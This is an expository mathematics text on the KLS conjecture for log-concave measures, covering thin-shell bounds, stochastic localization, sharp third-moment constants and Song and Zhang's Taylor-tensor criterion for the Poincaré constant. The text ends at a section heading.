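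Chen had tracked powers of the eigenvalues. Guan used functions that almost ignore eigenvalues below a threshold. Klartag and Lehec (2025), in *Thin-shell bounds via parallel coupling*, give a version in which the threshold r lies between 2 and 3 and f(x) equals x² above r and e^(D(x−r)) below r − 1/D. Writing Tr f(A_t) for the sum of f over the eigenvalues, they show that

d/dt E Tr f(A_t) ≤ C(1/t + D²/√t) E Tr f(A_t).

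Setting D = t^(−1/4) makes the two terms in the bracket equal, and E Tr f(A_t) then grows by at most a constant factor when t grows by a constant factor. The proof steps back through the times t, t/2⁸, t/2¹⁶ and so on. The threshold starts at 3 and drops slightly at each step, but never below 2. Each step back from a time s multiplies the bound by a constant factor and adds an error of about n·exp(−s^(−1/8)), which comes from the eigenvalues below the new threshold. The errors shrink so fast that their sum is comparable to the first. At very early times, an eigenvalue above 2 is extremely unlikely. The expected number of eigenvalues that are at least 3 at time t is therefore at most Cn·exp(−t^(−1/8)).

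The growth estimate relies on a bound for third moments that does not involve τ_n. Let Y have mean zero and be strongly log-concave with constant t, let λ_i be the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix, and let Y_i be its coordinates in the corresponding eigenbasis. For each k, the sum of (E Y_iY_jY_k)² over all i and j with λ_i, λ_j ≤ u is at most 4u^(3/2)λ_k/√t. The proof uses the projection of Y onto the span of the eigenvectors with eigenvalue at most u. Klartag's improved Lichnerowicz inequality bounds the Poincaré constant of this projection by √(u/t), and the Cauchy–Schwarz argument that bounds τ_n by C_P then gives this bound on the sum.

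Guan deduced that the thin-shell constant σ_n is at most C log log n. Also in December 2024, Klartag and Lehec used the covariance bound to prove the slicing conjecture in *Affirmative Resolution of Bourgain's Slicing Problem using Guan's Bound*.

### The thin-shell theorem

In July 2025 Klartag and Lehec removed the factor log log n and proved that Var(|X|²) ≤ Cn. They start from an inequality of Barthe and Klartag. If F has mean zero under a log-concave measure μ and its gradient also averages to zero, then

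Var(F) ≤ Σ_i ‖∂_iF‖²_{H⁻¹},

where ‖g‖_{H⁻¹} is the largest value of ∫gu dμ over functions u with ∫|∇u|² dμ ≤ 1. For F(x) = |x|² − n this gives Var(|X|²) ≤ 4Σ_i‖x_i‖²_{H⁻¹}, so it is enough to bound the sum by a multiple of n.

These norms are related to how far mass must move to turn one measure into another. The exponential tilt μ_z is the measure μ reweighted by e^(z·x) and normalized. For small ε, tilting by εe_i, where e_i is the i-th coordinate vector, multiplies the density by about 1 + εx_i. If each point of μ moves a short distance to produce this tilt, the root-mean-square distance divided by ε is at least ‖x_i‖_{H⁻¹} in the limit as ε → 0. Any explicit pairing of points of μ with points of its tilts therefore gives an upper bound on the norms.

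Stochastic localization supplies such a pairing. Start the process c_t at a point z instead of 0, and let it follow

dc_t = a(t, c_t) dt + dB_t,

where a(t, c) is the mean of the density proportional to e^(c·x − t|x|²/2)ρ(x). As t grows, c_t/t converges to a random point with distribution μ_z. Running the process from 0 and from z with the same Brownian motion produces a point of μ and a point of μ_z together. Klartag and Lehec call this a parallel coupling, because both paths take the same random steps.

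The noise cancels when one path is subtracted from the other. The derivative M_t of c_t with respect to its starting point therefore satisfies an ordinary differential equation, dM_t/dt = A_tM_t with M_0 = Id. Since ‖A_t‖ ≤ 1/t, the distance between the two paths grows no faster than t. Divided by t, it never increases, so its value at time 1 bounds its limit. If λ_1(t) ≥ … ≥ λ_n(t) are the eigenvalues of A_t, this leads to

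Σ_i ‖x_i‖²_{H⁻¹} ≤ E‖M_1‖² ≤ E Σ_k exp(2∫₀¹ λ_k(t) dt).

Let T_k be the first time that λ_k exceeds 3. Before T_k, λ_k is at most 3, and afterwards it is at most 1/t, so the k-th term is at most e⁶(1 + T_k^(−2)). At time T_k, at least k eigenvalues are 3 or more. By a version of the counting estimate that allows for random times, the probability that T_k ≤ t is at most C(n/k)·exp(−t^(−1/8)). The expected k-th term is then at most C(1 + log(n/k))¹⁶. This bound is a power of log n for k = 1 and a constant for k proportional to n, and the sum over all k is at most Cn.

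### The sharp constant

For a standard Gaussian vector Var(|X|²) = 2n, and for the isotropic cube it is 4n/5. Chen and Klartag (2026), in *Digesting the proof of the sharp thin-shell inequality*, show that the largest possible value is 8n:

Var(|X|²) ≤ 8n for every isotropic log-concave X.

Independent centred exponentials give equality. If E is a standard exponential variable, its first four moments are 1, 2, 6 and 24. For Z = E − 1 this gives E Z² = 1 and

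E Z⁴ = 24 − 4·6 + 6·2 − 4 + 1 = 9,

so Var(Z²) = 9 − 1 = 8. Variances of independent variables add, so n such coordinates give 8n.

The proof uses no random process. Suppose that μ has a smooth density e^(−V) on a bounded convex set. By a theorem of Cordero-Erausquin and Klartag, there is a convex function φ such that e^(−φ) is the density of a probability measure ν and the map y ↦ ∇φ(y) carries ν to μ. The measure μ is then the moment measure of φ. The change-of-variables formula gives

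e^(−V(∇φ)) det ∇²φ = e^(−φ).

An equation of this type, which prescribes the determinant of a Hessian, is a Monge–Ampère equation.

Let G = ∇²φ. This matrix is positive definite at every point, so it defines a Riemannian metric, a way of measuring lengths that varies from place to place. In this metric the squared length of the gradient of u is G^(−1)∇u·∇u, and the Brascamp–Lieb inequality for ν becomes

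Var_ν(u) ≤ ∫ G^(−1)∇u·∇u dν.

This is a Poincaré inequality with constant 1, whatever the measure μ. What remains is to bound the size of G.

Integration by parts connects G to the thin-shell problem. For a test function g,

∫ x_i g dμ = ∫ ∂_iφ · g(∇φ) dν = ∫ Σ_j G_ij (∂_jg)(∇φ) dν.

Taking g = x_j shows that G averages to the identity under ν. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the right side gives ‖x_i‖²_{H⁻¹} ≤ ∫Σ_j G_ij² dν. Summing over i then gives

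Var(|X|²) ≤ 4N, where N = ∫ ‖G‖² dν.

Chen and Klartag prove that N ≤ 2n by comparing N with the energy

D = ∫ Σ_ij G^(−1)∇G_ij·∇G_ij dν.

Since G has mean Id, the variances of its entries add up to N − n. Applying the Brascamp–Lieb inequality to each entry gives N − n ≤ D.

For the opposite comparison they take the logarithm of the Monge–Ampère equation, differentiate twice, multiply by G and integrate. The result is N = D + Q + R, where R ≥ 0 because V is convex. At a given point, choose coordinates in which G is diagonal with entries λ_i, and write φ_ijk for the third derivatives of φ. The integrands of D and Q are then

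Σ φ_ijk²/λ_i and Σ λ_i φ_ijk²/(λ_jλ_k).

Subtracting the first from the second leaves a sum of φ_ijk²(λ_i² − λ_jλ_k)/(λ_iλ_jλ_k). The order of the indices in φ_ijk does not matter, so one may average the bracket over the three cyclic permutations of i, j and k. The average is (λ_i² + λ_j² + λ_k² − λ_iλ_j − λ_jλ_k − λ_kλ_i)/3, which is never negative. Hence Q ≥ D, and

N ≥ 2D ≥ 2(N − n).

Rearranging gives N ≤ 2n.

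For the centred exponential on the line, φ(y) = e^y − y and G = e^y. Under ν, the variable e^y has the standard exponential distribution, so N = 2 and D = Q = 1. The term R is zero because V is linear, and every inequality in the argument holds with equality.

### From one quadratic function to all of them

The same calculation bounds the full array of third moments. Chen and Klartag obtain

Σ_ijk (E X_iX_jX_k)² ≤ 4n,

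again with equality for independent exponentials. This is a bound on an average. The left side is the sum of ‖E[X_k X⊗X]‖² over the n coordinates, so a typical term is at most 4, but the inequality does not prevent a single term from being as large as 4n. The constant τ_n depends on the worst direction.

Letwin proved the stronger statement that is needed for τ_n:

Var(X·MX) ≤ 8 Tr(M²) for every symmetric matrix M.

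The gradient of x·Mx is 2Mx, and its mean squared length is 4Tr(M²). The inequality is therefore the KLS conjecture for quadratic functions, with constant 2. The case M = Id shows that 2 is the best possible constant.

Letwin first generalizes the bound on N to

∫ Tr(BGBG) dν ≤ 2 Tr(B²)

for symmetric B. When B has no negative eigenvalues, the proof follows the previous one with B^(1/2)GB^(1/2), whose mean is B, in place of G. This does not yet cover quadratic forms, because applying the inequality of Barthe and Klartag directly to x·Mx leads to ∫‖GM‖² dν. That integral differs from the one above when G and M do not commute.

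Letwin avoids this by changing the random vector. Let |M| be the matrix with the same eigenvectors as M, whose eigenvalues are the absolute values of M's. For invertible M, write M = S|M|, where S has eigenvalues ±1, and set Z = |M|^(1/2)X. Then X·MX = Z·SZ. For Z, the matrix |M|^(1/2)G|M|^(1/2) replaces G, and multiplying it by the orthogonal matrix S does not change its norm. The variance is therefore at most 4∫Tr(|M|G|M|G) dν, which is at most 8Tr(M²). Bizeul's *Optimal MM∗ bounds for convex bodies* (2026) also presents the estimate as a minor adaptation of Chen and Klartag's argument.

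The bound on τ_n now takes a few lines. Fix an isotropic log-concave X and a unit vector θ, and let M = E[(θ·X) X⊗X]. As before, ‖M‖² is the mean of (θ·X)(X·MX), and θ·X has mean 0 and variance 1. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and Letwin's bound therefore give

‖M‖² ≤ √Var(X·MX) ≤ √8 ‖M‖.

Hence ‖M‖² ≤ 8. This holds for every X and θ, so

τ_n² ≤ 8 in every dimension.

Inserting this into the 2023 formula C_P ≤ C√(τ_n² log n) gives

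C_P ≤ C√log n, or ψ_n ≤ C(log n)^(1/4).

This was the best bound for general log-concave measures until October 2026.

### Why a logarithm remained

A better estimate of τ_n could improve only the constant in this result. For a product of centred exponentials and θ along a coordinate axis, the matrix E[(θ·X) X⊗X] has a single non-zero entry, E Z³ = 2. So τ_n² lies between 4 and 8. The logarithm comes from t₁ = c/(τ_n² log n), the time up to which the largest eigenvalue of A_t stays bounded.

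The same product shows that t₁ has the right order of magnitude. Localization acts on each coordinate separately, so A_t is diagonal with independent entries. For small t, the density in one coordinate is close to an exponential with decay rate 1 − s, where s is that coordinate of c_t. The variance is then about 1/(1 − s)², which exceeds 2 when s is 0.3. The noise W_t pushes s that far with probability roughly e^(−0.045/t). This probability is tiny for one coordinate, but at least one of the n coordinates probably gets that far once t is a little larger than 0.045/log n. The largest eigenvalue then exceeds 2, even though the Poincaré constant of the product is only 4.

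Taking t later than t₁ does not help. After t₁ the only general bound is ‖A_t‖ ≤ 1/t, and from it the improved Lichnerowicz inequality gives only C_P(p_t) ≤ 1/t. Passing from p_t back to the original measure μ would then give C_P(μ) ≤ C/t, but this step requires t to be at most a constant times 1/C_P(μ), which already implies a bound of this form.

The thin-shell proof avoids this problem because it adds up contributions from all n eigenvalues, and a few large ones hardly affect the total. The slicing conjecture can also be proved by averaging over the eigenvalues. In *A note on slicing*, Klartag and Lehec (2026) follow log det A_t, the sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues. From τ_n² ≤ 8 they deduce that E log det A_t ≥ −5nt, and comparing entropies then gives vol(K)^(−1/n) ≤ √(5/π) for every isotropic convex body K. A universal bound of this kind is equivalent to the slicing conjecture.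 The Poincaré constant, however, depends on the worst function, which may vary only in the few directions where the eigenvalues are large.

### Measures with coordinate symmetries

In *A dimension-free bound for the isoperimetric constant of unconditional log-concave measures*, dated 1 October 2026, Mikulincer and Zadik proved the full KLS conjecture for log-concave measures that stay the same when any coordinate changes sign. Their method uses neither localization nor third moments. For such a measure, one can choose a first eigenfunction that is odd in one coordinate and even in all the others. They stretch the coordinates so that the density vanishes where any coordinate is zero, and add terms to the Laplace operator that compare a function with its mirror images. These terms, which come from the theory of Dunkl operators, vanish for functions that are even in the relevant coordinate and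 add energy for odd ones. The added energy lets them bound the lowest non-zero eigenvalue from below. The stretched measure is not log-concave, but a map that never increases distances carries it back to the original measure, so its Poincaré bound holds there too. By a rough count, their universal constant is near 10¹². The argument depends on the mirror symmetries, which a general log-concave measure does not have.

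## 1 October 2026: Song and Zhang's criterion for a bounded Poincaré constant

The first version of Song and Zhang's paper, dated 1 October 2026, contains a criterion for bounding C_P that involves no random process. It therefore avoids the largest eigenvalue of A_t, the source of the remaining logarithm. The criterion concerns the average of a function under exponential tilts of μ, and reduces the KLS conjecture to one moment estimate for each degree d = 1, 2, 3, …

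### Tilts on the line

Let μ be a log-concave measure on the line with mean 0 and variance 1, and let M(z) = ∫e^(zx) dμ be its Laplace transform. Log-concave densities decay at least exponentially, so M(z) is finite for z near 0. As in the thin-shell proof, the exponential tilt μ_z is a reweighting of μ. The weight here is e^(zx)/M(z), which moves mass to the right if z > 0 and to the left if z < 0.

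Tilting a standard Gaussian by z translates it by z, because e^(zx)e^(−x²/2) is proportional to e^(−(x−z)²/2). Tilting the exponential density e^(−y) on y ≥ 0 by z is possible only for z < 1, and gives (1 − z)e^(−(1−z)y), which is the same distribution stretched by a factor of 1/(1 − z).

The tilt average of a function f is its mean under the tilted measure:

F_f(z) = ∫ f dμ_z = ∫ f(x)e^(zx) dμ / M(z).

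Differentiating the quotient shows that F_f′(z) is the covariance of f and x under μ_z. The first Taylor coefficient at zero is therefore

T_1 f = Cov_μ(f, x).

It measures only the linear correlation between f and x. If μ is symmetric, for example, T_1 f vanishes for every even function f. The next two coefficients are

T_2 f = (1/2) ∫ f·(x² − 1) dμ and T_3 f = (1/6) ∫ f·(x³ − 3x − m₃) dμ,

where m₃ is the third moment of μ. For a symmetric μ and f = x² − 1, the first coefficient is zero but the second is half the variance of x². Each further degree tests f against a polynomial of that degree.

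### Taylor tensors in n dimensions

In n dimensions, z is a vector, the weight is e^(z·x)/M(z), and the d-th derivative of F_f at zero is an array with n^d entries. The Taylor tensor T_d f is this array divided by d!. The Hilbert–Schmidt norm of a tensor T is denoted |T|, and ‖f‖ denotes (∫f² dμ)^(1/2). For an isotropic μ, T_1 f is the vector ∫ f(x)x dμ and T_2 f is the matrix (1/2)∫ f·(x⊗x − Id) dμ. The entries of T_1 f are the covariances of f with the coordinates.

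Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the Poincaré Constant of Isotropic Log-Concave Measures*, use a formula that covers every degree. Expand the weight in powers of z:

e^(z·x)/M(z) = Σ_d ⟨A_d(x), z^(⊗d)⟩/d!.

Here z^(⊗d) is the tensor whose entries are the products of d coordinates of z, and ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies two tensors entry by entry and adds up the results. The entries of A_d are polynomials of degree d in x, known as Appell polynomials. Multiplying by f and integrating gives

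T_d f = (1/d!) ∫ f A_d dμ.

Li and Zadik (2026), in *Functional inequalities from the fundamental limits of Bayesian estimation*, describe the entries of d!·T_d f as mixed cumulants of f(X) with d coordinates of X. When f is linear, these are ordinary cumulants, because the tilt average of the coordinate x_i is the i-th partial derivative of log M, and the derivatives of log M at zero are the cumulants of μ.

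The Hilbert–Schmidt norm can be large even if the Taylor coefficients in every direction are small. Let μ be the standard Gaussian and f(x) = (|x|² − n)/√(2n), which has mean 0 and norm 1. Then T_2 f = Id/√(2n). The second Taylor coefficient along any unit vector θ is 1/√(2n), which tends to zero as n grows, but |T_2 f|² = n · 1/(2n) = 1/2 in every dimension.

Bizeul and colleagues trace the use of tilts in the slicing problem to a 2006 paper by Klartag. *The isotropic position and the reverse Santaló inequality* (2011) explains that the 2006 question was whether every convex body K has another convex body T close to it with a bounded isotropic constant. The isotropic constant of T is vol(T)^(−1/n) after a linear map has made T isotropic. Klartag proved that such a T always exists by using the logarithm of the Laplace transform to find a suitable log-concave density on K, then building T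 from that density. In the 2023 work on the KLS constant, Klartag treated stochastic localization as a random tilt combined with a Gaussian factor, and called the vector c_t the tilt process.

### The criterion

The statement is Theorem 5.1 in the first version of Song and Zhang's paper. In the form that Bizeul and colleagues give it, μ is a log-concave measure with mean zero and covariance matrix at most the identity, and R ≥ 1 is a number for which

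|T_d f| ≤ R^d ‖f‖ for every square-integrable f and every d ≥ 1.

Then

C_P(μ) ≤ CR²,

with C universal. The theorem is stated for the smooth measures that approximate a general μ, and a uniform bound on C_P passes to the limit.

The square is the natural power of R because stretching space by a factor σ multiplies T_d f by σ^d, and hence R by σ, while multiplying C_P by σ². The covariance condition only fixes the scale, since the inequality for d = 1 already implies ‖Cov(μ)‖ ≤ R².

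At first sight the hypothesis may look as hard to check as the Poincaré inequality, because both concern all functions f. The difference is that for each degree one can write down the worst f. Given a symmetric tensor T of order d, define the polynomial

p_T(x) = ⟨T, A_d(x)⟩/d!.

The formula for T_d f gives ⟨T_d f, T⟩ = ∫ f p_T dμ. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the largest value of this integral over functions with ‖f‖ = 1 is ‖p_T‖, and a multiple of p_T attains it. Let c_d be the largest value of |T_d f| over all f with ‖f‖ = 1. Then c_d is also the largest value of ‖p_T‖ over symmetric tensors with |T| = 1, and the hypothesis becomes c_d ≤ R^d. This hypothesis involves no gradients. For each d, it concerns only polynomials of degree d and depends only on the moments of μ up to order 2d.

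Dimension-free bounds for the first two degrees were available before October. For an isotropic measure p_T is a linear function when d = 1, and c_1 = 1. When d = 2, T is a symmetric matrix and p_T(x) = (x·Tx − Tr T)/2. Letwin's inequality Var(X·TX) ≤ 8 Tr(T²) then gives

c_2² ≤ 8/4 = 2.

The criterion requires similar bounds for all higher degrees, but they may grow geometrically with d. Li and Zadik point out that all three October 2026 proofs of the general conjecture depend on a bound of this form with a universal R.

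### How much the criterion gives away

Very little, because a converse holds. The weight e^(z·x)/M(z) has gradient z·e^(z·x)/M(z) in x, so differentiating an Appell polynomial lowers its degree by one. In one dimension, with p_d = A_d/d!, this means that p_d′ = p_(d−1). In n dimensions, the partial derivative of p_T in the i-th coordinate is p_(T_i), where T_i is the tensor of order d − 1 obtained by fixing the first index of T at i. Since p_T has mean zero, the Poincaré inequality gives

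‖p_T‖² ≤ C_P Σ_i ‖p_(T_i)‖² ≤ C_P c_(d−1)² Σ_i |T_i|² = C_P c_(d−1)² |T|².

Hence c_d² ≤ C_P c_(d−1)². Since c_1² = ‖Cov(μ)‖ ≤ C_P, we have c_d² ≤ C_P^d for every d. An isotropic measure therefore satisfies the hypothesis with R = √C_P, and the smallest R² agrees with C_P up to a universal factor. The KLS conjecture holds exactly when a single R works for all isotropic log-concave measures in all dimensions.

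Li and Zadik later gave an explicit version. If f has mean zero and norm 1, then for every s > 0

‖f‖²_{H⁻¹} ≤ s + Σ_(d≥1) |T_d f|²/s^(d−1).

The left side is the squared dual norm that Klartag and Lehec used for the thin-shell theorem, and its largest value over such f is C_P. If |T_d f| ≤ R^d, setting s = 2R² makes the sum at most 2R², so that

R² ≤ C_P ≤ 4R²

for an isotropic log-concave measure, where R is the smallest number that satisfies the hypothesis.

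The converse does not need log-concavity, but the criterion does. Let X be 1 or −1 with probability 1/2 each. The function f(x) = x has the tilt average

tanh z = z − z³/3 + 2z⁵/15 − …,

and none of these coefficients exceeds 1 in absolute value. Every other function on the two points is a constant plus a multiple of x, so the hypothesis holds with R = 1. The Poincaré constant is nevertheless infinite, since a smooth function can take different values at the two points and be constant near each of them. Moments alone do not rule out a gap in the support.

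A more elementary route, which works for any distribution, fails for a different reason. Suppose that one observes √t·X plus standard Gaussian noise and tries to estimate f(X). Li and Zadik show that the KLS conjecture is equivalent to the statement that, at some fixed t, a fixed share of the variance of every f stays unexplained. An inequality of Schramm and Wein bounds the share that polynomial estimators of degree at most D can explain by

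Σ_(d≤D) d!·t^d |T_d f|²

for functions of norm 1. If the only information is |T_d f| ≤ R^d, the factor d! makes this bound grow without limit as D increases, however small t is. Li and Zadik's sum has no such factor.

Song and Zhang's proof starts from the first eigenfunction of L and repeatedly applies (−L)^(−1) and the gradient. Bizeul and colleagues compare one of its ideas to the higher-order Stein kernels that Fathi constructed in 2021. Both use the fact that, for a function u with mean zero, the integral of u against a test function g equals the integral of ∇(−L)^(−1)u against ∇g.

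### Analyticity

The hypothesis implies that F_f extends to an analytic function on the ball of complex vectors z with |z| < 1/R. The degree-d term of its Taylor series is ⟨T_d f, z^(⊗d)⟩, and its absolute value is at most |T_d f|·|z|^d ≤ (R|z|)^d ‖f‖, so the series converges on that ball. Bizeul and colleagues ask whether the criterion has a complex-analytic proof, and say they do not know of one.

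Such a proof would have to use more than the existence of the ball. For z = a + ib, the value F_f(z) depends on the distribution of X only through a·X, b·X and the conditional mean of f given these two numbers, so whether F_f extends analytically near zero is a two-dimensional question. Since log-concave tails decay exponentially, F_f extends to a ball whose radius is the same for all isotropic log-concave measures in all dimensions, without assuming the KLS conjecture. The criterion's hypothesis is stronger because the Hilbert–Schmidt norm adds up the contributions of all n^d entries.

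### The Gaussian

For the standard Gaussian in n dimensions M(z) = e^(|z|²/2), and the weight is e^(z·x − |z|²/2). This is the generating function of the Hermite polynomials, so the Appell polynomials are Hermite polynomials here. Multiplying the weights for two vectors z and w and integrating gives

∫ e^(z·x − |z|²/2) e^(w·x − |w|²/2) dμ = e^(|z+w|²/2 − |z|²/2 − |w|²/2) = e^(z·w).

The right side contains only terms with equal degrees in z and w, so Hermite polynomials of different degrees are orthogonal. The term of degree d in each is (z·w)^d/d!, and (z·w)^d = ⟨z^(⊗d), w^(⊗d)⟩. Tensors of the form z^(⊗d) span all symmetric tensors of order d. Therefore

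∫ p_S p_T dμ = ⟨S, T⟩/d!

for all symmetric S and T of order d.

Any square-integrable f is a sum of Hermite parts f_d, one for each degree. Write f_d = p_S. Its squared norm is |S|²/d!. The other parts of f are orthogonal to p_T, so ⟨T_d f, T⟩ = ⟨S, T⟩/d! for every T, and T_d f = S/d!. It follows that

|T_d f|² = |S|²/(d!)² = ‖f_d‖²/d!.

The largest value over functions of norm 1 is c_d² = 1/d!. This never exceeds 1, and it equals 1 for d = 1, so the smallest R is 1.

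The Poincaré constant is also 1. Putting c_d² = 1/d! into Li and Zadik's inequality gives C_P ≤ s·e^(1/s). This bound is smallest at s = 1, where it equals e ≈ 2.72.

### The centred exponential

Let Y have density e^(−y) on y ≥ 0, and let X = Y − 1. The shift cancels in the weight, which is e^(zy)/∫₀^∞ e^((z−1)u) du = (1 − z)e^(zy). The coefficient of z^d in its expansion is

p_d = y^d/d! − y^(d−1)/(d−1)!.

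For d = 1 this is y − 1 = x, and for d = 2 it is y²/2 − y = (x² − 1)/2, in agreement with the general formulas. Since the k-th moment of Y is k!, squaring and integrating gives

‖p_d‖² = (2d)!/(d!)² − 2(2d−1)!/(d!(d−1)!) + (2d−2)!/((d−1)!)².

The first two terms cancel, because (2d)! = 2d·(2d−1)! and d! = d·(d−1)!. What remains is the binomial coefficient

c_d² = (2d−2 choose d−1),

whose first values are 1, 2, 6, 20 and 70. At d = 2 this equals the general bound c_2² ≤ 2.

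These binomial coefficients are at most 4^(d−1), so the hypothesis holds with R = 2. No smaller R works for every d, because the ratio of consecutive coefficients approaches 4 as d grows. For example, R = √2 suffices for d = 1, 2 and 3 but fails at d = 4, where the coefficient is 20 and the bound is 16.

The Poincaré constant of this measure is 4, and the functions e^(ay) come arbitrarily close to attaining it as a tends to 1/2. Their tilt averages are

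F_f(z) = (1 − z)/(1 − a − z),

which have a pole at z = 1 − a. As a tends to 1/2, the pole approaches 1/2 = 1/R. The functions that nearly attain the Poincaré constant are thus also the ones whose Taylor series have the smallest radius of convergence. With the exponential's values of c_d, the right side of Li and Zadik's inequality is s + 1/√(1 − 4/s) for s > 4, and its minimum is about 7.2.

For the uniform measure on [−√3, √3], p_1 = x, and each later p_d is the antiderivative of p_(d−1) with mean zero. Integrating the Fourier series of x term by term gives c_d² = 2(3/π²)^d (1 + 2^(−2d) + 3^(−2d) + …), which equals 1 for d = 1 and decreases as d grows. The table lists all three measures.

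| Measure | c_d² for d = 1, 2, 3 | Smallest R | C_P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | 1, 1/2, 1/6 | 1 | 1 |
| Uniform on [−√3, √3] | 1, 1/5, 2/35 | 1 | 12/π² ≈ 1.22 |
| Centred exponential | 1, 2, 6 | 2 | 4 |

A product of n centred exponentials has C_P = 4 for every n. The inequality c_d² ≤ C_P c_(d−1)² therefore gives c_d² ≤ 4^(d−1), so R = 2 works in every dimension. The bounds on the product's Taylor tensors, which are averages over the whole measure, do not change with n, but the time for which stochastic localization keeps the largest covariance eigenvalue below 2 does.

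## How the criterion is proved

Bizeul and colleagues present Song and Zhang's argument as a proof by contradiction. It starts from the first eigenfunction f of −L and builds a sequence of functions. Each new function comes from taking the gradient of the last one, subtracting the gradient's mean, applying (−L)^(−1) and rescaling. The squared lengths of the subtracted means add up to λ1, apart from a remainder that tends to zero. Log-concavity ensures that the functions in the sequence vary almost as slowly as f. An identity for exponential tilts then expresses each mean in terms of Taylor tensors of earlier functions, with the degree rising at every step back, and the hypothesis |T_d f| ≤ R^d ‖f‖ bounds those tensors. If λ1R² were very small, the squared lengths would add up to less than λ1/2, which is impossible. So λ1R² is at least a universal constant, and C_P = 1/λ1 is at most a constant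 times R².

As in the statement of the criterion, μ is a smooth approximating measure with mean zero and covariance at most the identity. It satisfies ∇²V ≥ a·Id for some a > 0. The constant a may be tiny, but the final bound does not depend on it. For a vector or tensor of functions, ‖·‖² is the sum of ∫u² dμ over all components u.

### When the mean gradient is small

The eigenfunction f satisfies ‖f‖ = 1 and ‖∇f‖² = λ1. Let p_1 = |∫∇f dμ|² be the squared length of its mean gradient. Klartag's 2023 estimates give a ≤ p_1 ≤ λ1²‖Cov(μ)‖ ≤ λ1². If p_1 were always at least a fixed fraction c > 0 of ‖∇f‖², these estimates would give the desired bound λ1 ≥ c.

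At a = 0, however, the Bochner and Poincaré estimates behind the lower bound cancel exactly. *Convexity, the spectrum of free Laplacians and geometric consequences* (Diez, 2026) describes the same balance in free probability, where non-commuting operators replace random variables. There, one more round of estimates on the centred part of the gradient is enough to prove C_P ≤ 10‖Cov‖, because second derivatives appear twice in the free Bochner formula, rather than once as in the classical one. Song and Zhang's proof, in the classical setting, has no fixed bound on the number of rounds.

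A one-dimensional example shows how small the mean gradient can be. Take the density proportional to e^(−y) on [0, T], with T large. Its variance is close to 1. The derivative of the first eigenfunction is a multiple of e^(y/2) sin(πy/T), and

λ1 = 1/4 + π²/T²,

so C_P stays below 4. Yet p_1 makes up only about 32π²/T³ of ‖f′‖² for large T. The exact share is 3.3 per cent for T = 20 and 0.03 per cent for T = 100. The KLS bound holds comfortably here, although the eigenfunction has almost no preferred direction.

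### The iteration and its energies

Write ∇_0 h = ∇h − ∫∇h dμ for the centred gradient. Set h_1 = f and

h_(i+1) = α_(i+1) (−L)^(−1) ∇_0 h_i,

where (−L)^(−1) acts on each component separately. Every gradient adds an index at the front, so h_1 is a single function, h_2 is a vector of n functions, h_3 is a matrix of n² functions, and ∇h_i has i indices. The positive number α_(i+1) is chosen to make

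‖∇h_(i+1)‖ = ‖∇_0 h_i‖.

If h_i is linear, its centred gradient is zero and all later members of the sequence are zero as well.

For a function g with mean zero, integration by parts gives ‖∇(−L)^(−1)g‖² = ∫ g·(−L)^(−1)g dμ. Expanding ∇_0 h_i in eigenfunctions therefore shows that 1/α_(i+1)² is a weighted average of 1/λ over the eigenvalues λ, with weights equal to their shares of ‖∇_0 h_i‖². Every λ in the expansion is at least λ1, so α_(i+1)² ≥ λ1. It can be close to λ1 only if slowly varying eigenfunctions make up most of ∇_0 h_i.

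Now let v_i = ‖∇h_i‖² be the energy at step i, and let p_i = |∫∇h_i dμ|². Subtracting the mean of a function lowers its squared norm by the square of that mean, so v_(i+1) = v_i − p_i. The energy starts at v_1 = λ1 and never increases, and for every N

λ1 = p_1 + p_2 + … + p_N + v_(N+1).

For the standard Gaussian, f is a coordinate function, p_1 = 1 = λ1, and the sequence ends immediately. For the uniform measure on [−√3, √3], f is √2 sin(πx/√12), and the first drop is p_1 = 2/3, which is 81 per cent of λ1 = π²/12. The next drop is zero because h_2 is even and its derivative is odd.

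The cut-off exponential takes much longer. Let h_i′ = e^(y/2)φ_i(y), so that φ_1 is a multiple of sin(πy/T). Apart from rescaling and subtracting the mean, each step replaces φ_i(y) by a weighted average of φ_i over the points y + r to the right of y, with weights proportional to e^(−r/2). The mean of r is 2, so each step moves φ_i about two units towards the origin. The mean gradient is proportional to ∫e^(−y/2)φ_i dy, which depends almost entirely on the values of φ_i near the origin. These values are small at first, so hardly any energy is lost. The losses grow when the bulk of φ_i reaches the origin, and the number of steps needed to lose half the energy is proportional to T.

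So a proof that loses even a small constant factor at every step would fail. The quantities to control are sums over the whole sequence, up to the smallest N with

v_(N+1) < λ1/2.

For this N the drops p_1, …, p_N add up to more than λ1/2. Such an N exists only if the energy falls below λ1/2, which follows from the next estimate.

### What log-concavity contributes

The Bochner identity, applied to each component of h_i, gives

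‖Lh_i‖² ≥ ‖∇²h_i‖² + a v_i.

The Hessian ∇²h_i is related to the gradient of the next member of the sequence. Integrating by parts and using −Lh_(i+1) = α_(i+1)∇_0 h_i, one finds

∫ ⟨∇²h_i, ∇h_(i+1)⟩ dμ = α_(i+1) ‖∇_0 h_i‖² = α_(i+1) v_(i+1).

Hence α_(i+1)∇h_(i+1) is the orthogonal projection of ∇²h_i onto the line spanned by ∇h_(i+1). Call the squared distance between the two

χ_i = ‖∇²h_i − α_(i+1)∇h_(i+1)‖².

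By Pythagoras, ‖∇²h_i‖² = α_(i+1)²v_(i+1) + χ_i. The first term on the right equals ‖Lh_(i+1)‖², again by the definition of h_(i+1). Substituting this into the Bochner inequality gives

‖Lh_i‖² ≥ ‖Lh_(i+1)‖² + χ_i + a v_i.

Bizeul and colleagues point out that the proof makes substantial use of log-concavity only here. At the start, ‖Lh_1‖² = λ1²‖f‖² = λ1². Adding up the inequalities over all i therefore yields

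Σχ_i + aΣv_i ≤ λ1².

Because a > 0, the energies v_i have a finite sum and tend to zero, so N exists. The inequality also shows that N is at most 2λ1/a, but the proof does not use this bound, which grows without limit as a tends to zero. The bound Σχ_i ≤ λ1² does not involve a.

The same inequality controls α. For 2 ≤ i ≤ N the energy v_i is still at least λ1/2, while ‖Lh_i‖² is at most λ1². Since ‖Lh_i‖² = α_i²v_i, this means that

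λ1 ≤ α_i² ≤ 2λ1 for 2 ≤ i ≤ N.

Up to step N, the centred gradients therefore consist largely of eigenfunctions whose eigenvalues are comparable to the lowest one. This fails for a density with two bumps separated by a deep valley of width about 1. There f is nearly constant on each bump, so its derivative is concentrated in the valley and varies on the scale of the valley's width. As a result, α_2² is of order 1 however small λ1 is, and ‖Lh_2‖² = α_2²v_2 is of order λ1, far above λ1².

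### Trading a step for a degree

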